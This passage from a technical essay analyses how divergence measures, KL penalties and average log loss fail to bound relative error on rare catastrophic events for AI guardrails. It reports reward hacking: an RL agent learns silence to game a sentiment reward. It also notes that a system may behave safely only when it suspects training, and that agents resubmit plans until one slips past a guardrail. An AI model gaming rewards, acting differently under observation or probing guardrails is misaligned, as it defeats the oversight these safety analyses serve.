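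D(P, Q) = ln max[P(x)/Q(x)] − ln min[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the maximum and minimum run over all complete outcomes x. It equals the max-divergence of P from Q plus the max-divergence of Q from P. They state that it bounds every conditional query, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let M be the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) and m the smallest. The odds of harm given E, under P, are

P(harm and E)/P(no harm and E).

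Every outcome in the numerator has at most M times its probability under Q, and every outcome in the denominator has at least m times its probability under Q. The odds under P are therefore at most M/m times the odds under Q. Exchanging the roles of M and m gives the matching lower limit, so

e^(−D) ≤ odds ratio ≤ e^D.

The probability of E cancels when we divide one joint probability by the other. If D is 0.01 and the conditional estimate is 10⁻⁶, the conditional probability is between 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, even if E has a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

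No smaller bound holds in general, because conditioning on just the two outcomes with the largest and smallest ratios changes the odds between them by exactly e^D. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) writes the distance in this form, as a maximum over pairs of outcomes, and notes that Bayesian statisticians had long used the same quantity, calling it the DeRobertis distance.

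A network's designer can use the distance to limit how much a local change affects other queries. In the alarm network, Chan and Darwiche wanted to lower one answer from 2.87 to 2.5 percent. They could do this by changing a single number in the alarm's table, which gave a distance of 0.995 and could have shifted the odds of some other query by a factor of up to 2.7. Adjusting all the numbers in the table together gave the same answer with a distance of 0.445, or a factor of at most 1.56. The distance is easy to compute here because, when only one table changes, the distance between the networks equals the distance between the old and new tables. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) attributes the measure's wide use to this convenience.

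*The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) reports that calculating the distance without such a shortcut is NP-complete, and that KL divergence is no easier in general. The distance also becomes infinite if the model wrongly gives zero probability to a single outcome, even one that has nothing to do with harm. A guardrail needs accurate odds only for harm queries, so a bound on the full distance requires more accuracy than the guardrail uses.

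### The same choice in privacy and cryptography

Two other fields have had to choose between ratios and differences when protecting against rare events. The first is differential privacy, which adds randomness to the answers computed from a database so that they reveal little about any one person. In its pure form, replacing one person's record may multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. That is a limit on max-divergence in both directions. The approximate form adds an allowance δ:

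P(A) ≤ e^ε Q(A) + δ.

Here P and Q are the distributions of the output before and after the replacement. Suppose an algorithm picks one record at random from a database of a million people and publishes it in full. Replacing your record matters only if the algorithm picks it, so the algorithm satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even though it violates somebody's privacy every time it runs. The pure definition forbids the algorithm at any ε, because your record could never appear in the output if it weren't in the database. Practitioners who use the approximate definition therefore choose δ well below one divided by the number of people. A guardrail certified "within 1 percent, give or take 0.001" has the same flaw at a threshold of one in a million, because the 0.001 allowance is a thousand times the threshold.

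Cryptographers work with even smaller probabilities. A security proof typically shows that an attacker has almost no chance of forging a signature when the scheme draws its random numbers from an ideal distribution. Real software draws from an approximation, so the proof must also show that the forger's chance stays tiny there. Cryptographers traditionally used total variation distance, which they call statistical distance, but it works only if the distance is smaller than the forging probability. *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography* (Bai, Langlois and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with Rényi divergence. Under this measure, switching to the approximation can only multiply a small forging probability by a bounded factor or, at worst, also raise it to a power below one.

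They calculated how many bits of precision this saves for BLISS, a signature scheme whose software stores a table of probabilities rounded to a fixed number of bits. The target was a forging probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ against an attacker who sees up to 2⁶⁴ signatures. Producing that many signatures takes about 2⁷⁹ random draws from the table. Under total variation, the errors of all the draws must add up to less than the forging probability, which requires 207 bits of precision. KL divergence with Pinsker's inequality requires 168. Under max-divergence, the combined error only has to stay within a small constant factor, so 79 bits suffice. That calculation does not depend on the forging probability, just as the max-divergence row of the table above does not depend on q. Rényi divergence of order 2 needs only 40 bits, but it guarantees security only up to the square root of the original forging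 probability.

Higher finite orders still require much less precision than total variation, without that drawback. If every stored probability has a relative error of at most r, the Rényi divergence of order α per draw is at most about αr²/2, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. With r = 2⁻³⁷, an order of 512 and 2⁶⁴ draws, the total is about 0.25. Under the general Rényi bound, an attack probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ then increases by less than a factor of two. A proof by total variation would need errors below 2⁻³²⁰ per draw.

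Additive distance is sometimes a better tool than the ratio. Some security definitions measure an attacker's success at telling two encrypted messages apart by the difference between two probabilities that may both be near one half. Additive distance suits these problems, as it suits a guardrail whose threshold is 0.5. Bai and colleagues found Rényi divergence awkward for these security problems and could apply it only to those in which anyone can generate fresh samples of both kinds.

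### A KL budget over a long output

Developers of language models also use KL divergence to limit how far reinforcement learning changes a model. They start with a base model trained to predict human text, then train it to produce outputs that score well on a reward, while penalising or capping the KL divergence of the new policy from the base model. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are the possible next tokens, or pieces of text. If the base model would cause a catastrophe once in a million outputs, we might hope that a policy close to it would be about as safe.

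In the notation above, the new policy takes the place of P and the base model the place of Q. The cheapest way to make event A certain is to sample from the base model and keep only the outputs in which A happens. Each surviving output becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the log ratio is ln(1/q) everywhere and the divergence is

ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats.

The divergence required doesn't depend on the length of the output. But the KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens, so a developer who allows an average of 0.01 nats per token allows 13.8 nats over 1,382 tokens, or roughly two pages. Smaller increases in the event's probability require far less divergence, as the two-coin formula shows.

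| Probability of A raised from 10⁻⁶ to | Total cost in nats | Tokens needed at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0059 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.082 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 622 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1,382 |

The risk can increase a thousandfold while the total divergence stays below the limit for a single token. Limiting each token's max-divergence to 0.01 wouldn't solve the problem, because the probability ratios multiply and can still reach a factor of a million over 1,382 tokens, so the limit on relative error has to apply to the whole output.

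Whether a policy uses its allowed divergence to make A more likely depends on the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) both derive the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This policy multiplies the base model's probability of each output y by e^(R(y)/β), where R(y) is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. At this optimum, shifting a little probability between outputs changes the expected reward and the penalty by equal amounts. If outputs in A earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^(1/β). A one-in-a-million event then has a probability of 2.2 percent if β = 0.1 and 99.8 percent if β = 0.05. Any relative error in the base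 model's odds for A carries over unchanged to the final odds.

A base model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to those people. Suppose the trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

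Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable theory of how the person behaves, giving more prior weight to theories with shorter programs. Each theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The variant's program is only slightly longer, by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and one further number. Past data can't count against the variant, because it predicted them equally well. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, and a policy can exploit this with a total KL divergence from the imitator roughly equal to those extra bits. Twenty bits, for instance, correspond to a probability of about one in a million, or 13.8 nats.

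More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already occurred, so the next unprecedented event has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. How much this matters in practice depends on two premises. The first is that a near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they support with earlier work on agents that seize control of their own reward. The second is that real neural networks resemble the ideal imitator, and they concede that their negative results concern an unrealistic algorithm.

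To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they fine-tuned an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the original model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They built an architecture that held the KL divergence over a whole 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats, because a conventional per-token penalty had failed. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that it outweighed the penalty, or a stronger penalty stopped it from learning at all. This is roughly what one would expect from the abrupt change between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

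With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on switching to silence and succeeded only part of the time. A 10-nat budget is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even that share of real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the agent's 89 percent of the time at 20 nats and 85 percent of the time at 10 nats.

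Lengthening the conversation while holding the total budget fixed lowered the divergence per token, but silences became no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the KL divergence per token. The experiment supports that advice well but supports the main theorem less directly, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its reward, and nothing catastrophic was at stake.

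They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation. A total variation limit counts a shift in probability the same whichever action receives it, so the agent shifts as much as the limit allows to whatever earns the most reward, even if a perfectly trustworthy base policy would never do it. A finite KL limit keeps an action's probability at zero if the base policy puts it at zero. It gives little protection against actions that are merely improbable, because KL is an average. Under a 10-nat limit, guaranteeing that an event's probability stays below one in a thousand would require the base model to assign it a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁶.

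A limit on the max-divergence of the whole output would be firmer, since with a limit of 10 nats no event could become more than 22,026 times as likely. Quantilization, which Cohen and colleagues mention as a close relative of KL regularisation, imposes such a limit. The agent samples from, say, the best-scoring hundredth of the base model's outputs, so any event is at most 100 times as likely as under the base model. But if the base model overestimates an event's probability a thousandfold, the event could still occur at up to 100,000 times the trusted person's rate.

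To address that overestimate, the paper proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any theory with enough posterior weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues used a similar committee of theories to put a cautious upper bound on harm, but here the cautious estimate is a lower bound. If the true description of the trusted person is among those theories, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the person would take an action, and any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the person. The imitator uses the leftover probability, which grows with the disagreement between theories, to ask a human for help. These requests become rarer over time. Nobody has yet found a tractable way to approximate this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of neural networks as a substitute where catastrophe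 is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant theory.

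## How wrong can a predictor with nearly optimal average loss be?

A predictor's average loss can be within 0.01 nats of the lowest attainable even if the predictor underestimates every risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten thousand. This matters because developers seldom prove a bound on the distance between a trained network and its reference distribution. Instead, they measure the network's average loss on test questions and treat a low average as a sign of accuracy.

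### The cost of one wrong answer

Take a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, and a predictor that answers q. The expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Subtracting the value at q = p, the lowest possible, leaves the excess loss,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is the same two-coin KL divergence as before. If both probabilities are small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the second term is close to q − p. With x for the ratio q/p, this gives

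excess log loss ≈ p(x − ln x − 1).

The expression in brackets depends only on the relative error, and it is zero when x is 1. So log loss penalises relative error, but multiplies the penalty by p.

| Factor by which the estimate is wrong | Excess loss if too low | Excess loss if too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19p | 0.31p |
| 10 | 1.40p | 6.70p |
| 100 | 3.62p | 94.4p |
| 1,000 | 5.91p | 992p |

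For a given p, the log-loss penalty for an overestimate grows with the factor of error, while the penalty for an underestimate grows only with the logarithm of that factor. The penalty for an underestimate is still unbounded, because −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero, and this gives log loss its reputation for punishing confident underestimates severely. Penalizing large overestimates more than equally large underestimates is wrong for a guardrail, since a false release can do vastly more harm than a false refusal.

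Three errors show how strongly the factor p matters. The second is the guardrail's mistake from the running example.

| Reference p | Estimate q | Excess log loss in nats | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0082 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 | 0.25 |

Estimating a catastrophe's probability as 10⁻⁷ when it is really 10⁻³ raises average log loss by as much as giving a fair coin a 56.4 percent chance of heads. Estimating it as 10⁻⁶ when it is really 10⁻⁵ raises the loss by as much as giving the coin a 50.26 percent chance. That second error is enough to make a guardrail give the wrong result if its threshold lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

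The Brier score is even worse than log loss at penalizing relative error on rare events. Its excess is the square of the additive error, (p − q)², which equals p²(1 − x)², so the penalty for a given relative error is proportional to p². The excess from an underestimate is at most p². A predictor that assigned probability zero in the one-in-a-thousand question would therefore have an excess Brier loss of only one millionth, while its expected log loss would be infinite.

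### An error budget

No query can have a negative excess loss, so a low average limits how many queries can be badly wrong. Suppose the average excess is ε and a certain error costs c nats. If more than a fraction ε/c of the queries had an error at least that costly, they alone would push the average above ε. This is Markov's inequality:

share of queries with such an error ≤ ε/c.

If the average excess loss is 0.01 nats, then on at most 0.01/7.4, or 0.14 percent, of queries can the true probability be one half while the predictor gives one in ten million. The guardrail's mistake could occur on every query, because 0.01/0.0082 is more than one. The tenfold error at 10⁻⁵ could also occur on every query, since 0.01 nats is about 700 times the average excess loss that would result.

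This calculation treats every query as a possible harm query, but most tests consist of ordinary questions. Suppose only one test query in 10,000 is about harm, and the predictor answers all the others perfectly. Then errors on the harm queries barely affect the average loss.

| Error on every harm query | Average excess over the whole test, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ called 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ called 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
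| 0.5 called 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Even the predictor in the last row, which assigns a probability of one in ten million to every catastrophe that has a 50 percent chance of happening, uses only 7 percent of an allowance of 0.01 nats. If it used the whole allowance on harm queries, it could lose 100 nats on each of them. Its estimate for an event with a 50 percent chance could then be below 10⁻⁸⁷.

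We can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose designers want to infer from the average alone that the predictor makes the tenfold error at 10⁻⁵ on no more than 1 percent of harm queries. The average excess would have to be below

0.01 × 0.0001 × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats,

about 700 million times smaller than 0.01.

### What a test would notice

Testers could examine only the harm queries. Suppose that each has a true probability of 10⁻⁵, that the predictor always answers 10⁻⁶, and that the testers can compare its loss with that of an ideal predictor, which always answers 10⁻⁵. The wrong predictor's loss is 0.000009 nats lower when no harm follows and ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher when harm does follow. It therefore beats the ideal predictor on 99,999 queries in 100,000 but has a higher total loss because of the remaining one.

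The average difference is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, while its standard deviation from query to query is about 2.3 × √p, or 0.0073. The standard error of an average over N queries, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is 0.0073/√N. For the difference to be twice its standard error, we need

N = (2 × 0.0073/0.000014)² ≈ 1.1 million

labelled queries, containing about ten or eleven real harms. A label here means that somebody knows whether harm followed, because they carried out the action or simulated it faithfully. With catastrophes, nobody could collect ten examples by carrying out the actions. If harm queries make up one in 10,000 of an ordinary test, the test also needs about ten billion questions to contain a million of them.

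Testers find larger errors sooner. If p is 10⁻³ and the estimate is 10⁻⁷, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harm within about 3,000 queries, and one harm is enough to discredit the estimate. If p is 0.5, five queries are usually enough. Errors near the threshold are the hardest to find, and the number of queries needed to find them is inversely proportional to p.

Testers can do somewhat better by counting harms instead of averaging losses, and they don't need an ideal predictor for comparison. Half a million of the queries whose true probability of harm is 10⁻⁵ should produce five harms on average, while the predictor's estimates imply an average of 0.5. The chance of three or more harms is 88 percent if the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 percent if the estimates are right.

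However, counting harms can miss errors that cancel. Suppose that one harm query in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻³ and all the others have 10⁻⁷. A predictor that answers every harm query with the average, 2 × 10⁻⁷, will predict the number of harms correctly, however long the test runs. Its excess log loss is only 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ nats per harm query. But if it is used as a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above one in a million, it will allow every action, including those with a thousand times the permitted risk.

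### Why training leaves the errors in place

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. The slope of the loss determines the direction of each adjustment and, for a given step size, how far the parameters move. For log loss, the slope with respect to the log-odds of the estimate q is q minus the outcome (1 or 0). If the true probability is p, this slope averages q − p, whose size is the additive error. So although log loss measures a kind of relative error, the average push towards a better estimate is proportional to the additive error.

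Suppose the log-odds for one kind of question were a single adjustable number, and each step moved it by the average slope. Raising the estimate from 10⁻⁷ to half the true probability p would take about 32 steps if p were 0.5, and about 9,200 if p were 10⁻³. Raising it from 10⁻⁶ to half of p would take about 220,000 steps if p were 10⁻⁵.

The push is also very uneven. At a true probability of 10⁻⁵, nearly every example lowers the estimate a little, and one in 100,000 raises it sharply. The standard deviation of the slope is about 350 times its mean. If training uses batches of a thousand harm queries, 99 percent of the batches contain no harm, and each of these lowers the estimate. A training set of 100,000 such queries has a 37 percent chance of containing no harm, in which case a predictor that answers zero has the lowest training loss.

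A real network has no separate parameter for each kind of question, so improvements to its harm estimates compete with improvements to everything else. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of harmful rare events. The Center, a research nonprofit, found a version of this problem in one of its own methods, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of features chosen to minimise a KL divergence. Researchers bound this divergence by formula instead of estimating it from samples, so it can in principle reflect events that no sample would contain, but it is still an average. A feature for "lethality" might help greatly in estimating the chance of catastrophe and be almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so selecting it would barely reduce the divergence.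 The Center lists finding a loss that is more sensitive to such differences as a major open question.

If the feature corrected the tenfold error on every harm query in the earlier test, it would lower the average loss by only 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Developers often penalize large parameters to keep networks simple, and even a tiny penalty would outweigh that gain.

### When deployment queries differ from test queries

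A guarantee about average loss applies only to the mix of queries it was averaged over. A predictor used as a guardrail receives only queries about harm, so queries that made up one in 10,000 of the test become 10,000 times as common. If the predictor errs only on these queries, by assigning a probability of one in ten million to catastrophes that have a 50% chance of happening, its average excess loss rises from 0.00074 nats in the test to 7.4 nats in use.

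If no query is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test, the average excess loss in deployment is at most R times the test average. With R at 10,000 and a test average of 0.01 nats, the limit is 100 nats per query, which is too high to be useful in practice. If deployment includes even one kind of query that the test left out, R is infinite and the test average puts no limit on the deployment average.

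Deployment can differ from testing in ways that favour the worst errors. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why an AI system that has passed a search for dangerous inputs may still behave catastrophically:

- Users may come across inputs that the testers never considered.
- Some users may look for dangerous inputs deliberately, with more resources than the testers had.
- A capable system may avoid harmful behaviour when it suspects that it is in training.

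The Center is discussing the system that acts, but the first two reasons apply equally to a guardrail's estimates. An agent that keeps submitting plans until one passes creates the same difficulty, because the queries that determine the outcome are then the ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### The measured losses of current models

Labs rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is therefore the average log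 loss in nats per token.

OpenAI's data give the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

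The values in the table are approximate. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 values and the last row come from 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The other values come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
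| Level at which models solved a series of open problems in mathematics | 0.76 |

At the pace since early 2026, the loss falls by 0.01 nats in about 23 days. It falls by 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats, the increase in average loss from a ten-thousandfold error on every harm query, in less than three minutes. This compares only scale, since a token of code isn't a yes-or-no question about harm, but it suggests how much smaller the effect of such errors on the loss is than any change developers track.

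These figures are total losses, but the error budget concerns the excess over the lowest attainable loss, which nobody knows. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, say that estimating this limit accurately with today's next-token language models is computationally infeasible. Researchers also fit curves to the losses of increasingly large models and extrapolate to a floor. But that floor may reflect the type of model rather than the text, and no extrapolation is precise to a billionth of a nat.

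The lowest achievable loss also depends on how much computation the predictor may use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) distinguishes between the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn and the part that looks random to it. For example, a short program produces every bit of a pseudorandom number generator's output, so a predictor with unlimited computation could reach a loss of zero, while any practical predictor does no better than guessing and loses 0.69 nats per bit. A network's loss can therefore stay far above the ideal predictor's after any feasible amount of training.

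The published figures set a lower limit on the excess loss of the older models. If later models reached 0.76 nats per token on the sample where GPT-4o scored 0.904, GPT-4o's excess was at least 0.14 nats per token. A model with that average excess on yes-or-no queries could assign a probability of one in ten million to events with an even chance of happening in 2 percent of the queries. For a model that scored 0.76, the excess could be anything from zero to 0.76.

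A flat loss curve doesn't show that a model has reached the floor. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone looking at the figures in 2025 might have put the floor near 0.9. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the sudden fall that followed came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the plateau had little to do with any limit in the text.

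The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens raise the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good, so an uncorrected change would distort comparisons between earlier and later models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab uses its own data and units, so for now only the shapes of the curves can be compared between companies.

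Developers also usually continue training a model after pretraining, so if a guardrail is built on the resulting model, the pretraining loss describes a different predictor from the one in use. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. The figures in oaoage show how much that stage can change. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

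### Does smooth generalisation keep rare errors small?

The error budget describes the worst arrangement of errors that a given average allows. A defender of learned predictors can reply that nothing in ordinary training produces this arrangement. A network uses the same parameters for common and rare questions, so what it learns about chemistry or software from millions of ordinary examples also shapes its answers about unusual accidents. Its relative errors might then be about as large on rare questions as on common ones.

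If a predictor's error in the log-odds had the same size δ on every query, a low average loss would be very informative. For small δ, the excess log loss on an event with probability p is about p(1 − p)δ²/2. If p(1 − p) averages 0.1 over the test, an average excess of 0.01 nats gives a δ of 0.45, which is a factor of 1.6 in the odds. Estimates for one-in-a-million events would be off by the same factor, and would be accurate enough for a guardrail with a modest safety margin.

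The disagreement is over whether δ stays the same size. One reason to think it might is that many rare events are combinations of common ones. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires twenty features of a network to be active together, each of which is active on one input in a hundred. Researchers can measure each frequency from a few thousand samples and multiply the results, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ for an event too rare to appear in any test.

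But the multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose some common cause switches on all twenty at once, on one input in a million. Each feature's own frequency changes by at most one part in 10,000, so the measurements look the same. Yet the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴. This error adds less than 0.0001 nats per query to the log loss. The network in the earlier two-theory example made the same kind of error when it missed the alarming theory.

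The evidence from real models is indirect. According to 杨, Pachocki expects that as losses approach the floor, tiny reductions will bring very large gains in ability. This could mean that the last hundredths of a nat come from a few rare, difficult tokens, and that a low average hides large errors on them until late in training. But small gains spread evenly across all tokens would also have large effects on long tasks. An improvement of 0.01 nats per token makes a correct 1,000-token text about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

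The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This counts somewhat against the defender, because it suggests that average loss is a poor guide to performance on any particular kind of question. But it is weak evidence about probabilities of harm, since a network could acquire abilities unpredictably and still have errors of similar size on common and rare queries. To settle the matter, researchers would need to check networks' estimates for events whose tiny probabilities they already know.

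## What does a relative-error guarantee cost in data and computation?

The most direct way to estimate a tiny probability p is to run the process N times independently, count the number of times X that the event happens, and take q = X/N as the estimate. With enough trials, this meets any accuracy target. An additive target needs the same number of trials for every event, but the number needed for a relative target grows in proportion to 1/p.

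### Plain sampling

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the additive cost. The chance that q misses p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting that chance to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) takes ln 40/0.0002, or about 18,400 trials. The formula doesn't contain p, so the number is the same for a coin toss as for a one-in-a-million catastrophe. For the catastrophe, 98 percent of such runs contain no event and give an estimate of zero. A run with one event gives an estimate about 54 times too high, though both estimates are well within 0.01 of the true probability.

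The multiplicative Chernoff bound gives the relative cost. The chance that q misses p by a fraction η of p or more is at most 2e^(−η²Np/3), so

N = 3 ln(2/δ)/(η²p).

For p = 10⁻⁶, the bound gives about 44 million trials for a relative error of 50 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is more than necessary, since a direct calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, shows that about 15 million are enough. Hoeffding's inequality, with ε set to half of 10⁻⁶, gives a much looser bound of 7.4 trillion trials. It allows for as much chance variation as a fair coin has, and a rare event's count varies far less.

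Researchers often report the relative standard error, which is the typical chance variation in an estimate as a fraction of the true probability p. For a rare event, it is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of trials. A relative standard error of 10 percent therefore requires Np = 100, or 100 million trials when p is one in a million.

| Goal | Trials | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
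| Additive error 0.01 | 18,400 | 18,400 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| Relative error 50 percent (Chernoff) | 44/p | 44,000 | 44 million | 44 billion |
| Relative standard error 10 percent | 100/p | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Upper bound of p from a clean run | 3/p | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |

Np is the expected number of events, so relative accuracy depends on how many events the sample contains, however rare they are. If the trials are real actions, a 10 percent relative standard error requires about a hundred real catastrophes. If they are simulations that take a second each, running 44 million takes 17 months on one computer or half a day on a thousand. A developer could do that for one important decision, but not for each of a billion actions a day.

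The last row of the table is for someone who only wants to show that p is below a limit. The probability that N trials are all clean is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np). If p were 3/N, that probability would be just under 5 percent, since e^(−3) is 0.0498. So N clean trials show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that p is below one in a million takes three million clean trials at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 million at 99 percent.

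Acceptable actions often fail this test. An action with half the permitted risk has only a 22 percent chance of completing three million trials without an event. The chance rises to 74 percent at a tenth of the permitted risk and 97 percent at a hundredth.

There is something circular about the Chernoff formula, because it contains p, the number we are trying to find. Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross got round this in *An Optimal Algorithm for Monte Carlo Estimation* (2000) by fixing the number of events in advance instead of the number of trials. Their stopping rule first calculates

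Y = 1 + (1 + η) × 4(e − 2) ln(2/δ)/η².

It then runs trials until it has counted at least Y events, and returns Y/N, where N is the number of trials. For a 50 percent error with 95 percent confidence, Y is 64.6, so sampling stops at the 65th event. That takes about 65,000 trials if p is 10⁻³ and 65 million if p is 10⁻⁶. The algorithm doesn't require knowing p in advance, but it never stops if the event is impossible.

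Dagum and his co-authors also proved that, for rare yes-or-no events, any method that only draws samples and meets the same guarantee needs at least a constant fraction of this many trials. Reducing the number further requires sampling from a different distribution, as importance sampling does, or knowing something about how the process works.

### Machines that almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had to deal with these numbers when they began using software for flight controls. Two papers published in 1993 both concluded that testing could not show that a program met a target like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

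Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times as strict, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000 units in parallel. One failure is also far too few for a good estimate.

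Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers fix its bugs and projects it forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the line stayed straight over twelve orders of magnitude.

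Butler and Finelli did find an exception: a system that receives one input a month, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. A guardrail that rarely makes decisions could also be tested quickly, if someone could tell after each simulated decision whether harm would have followed. They point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

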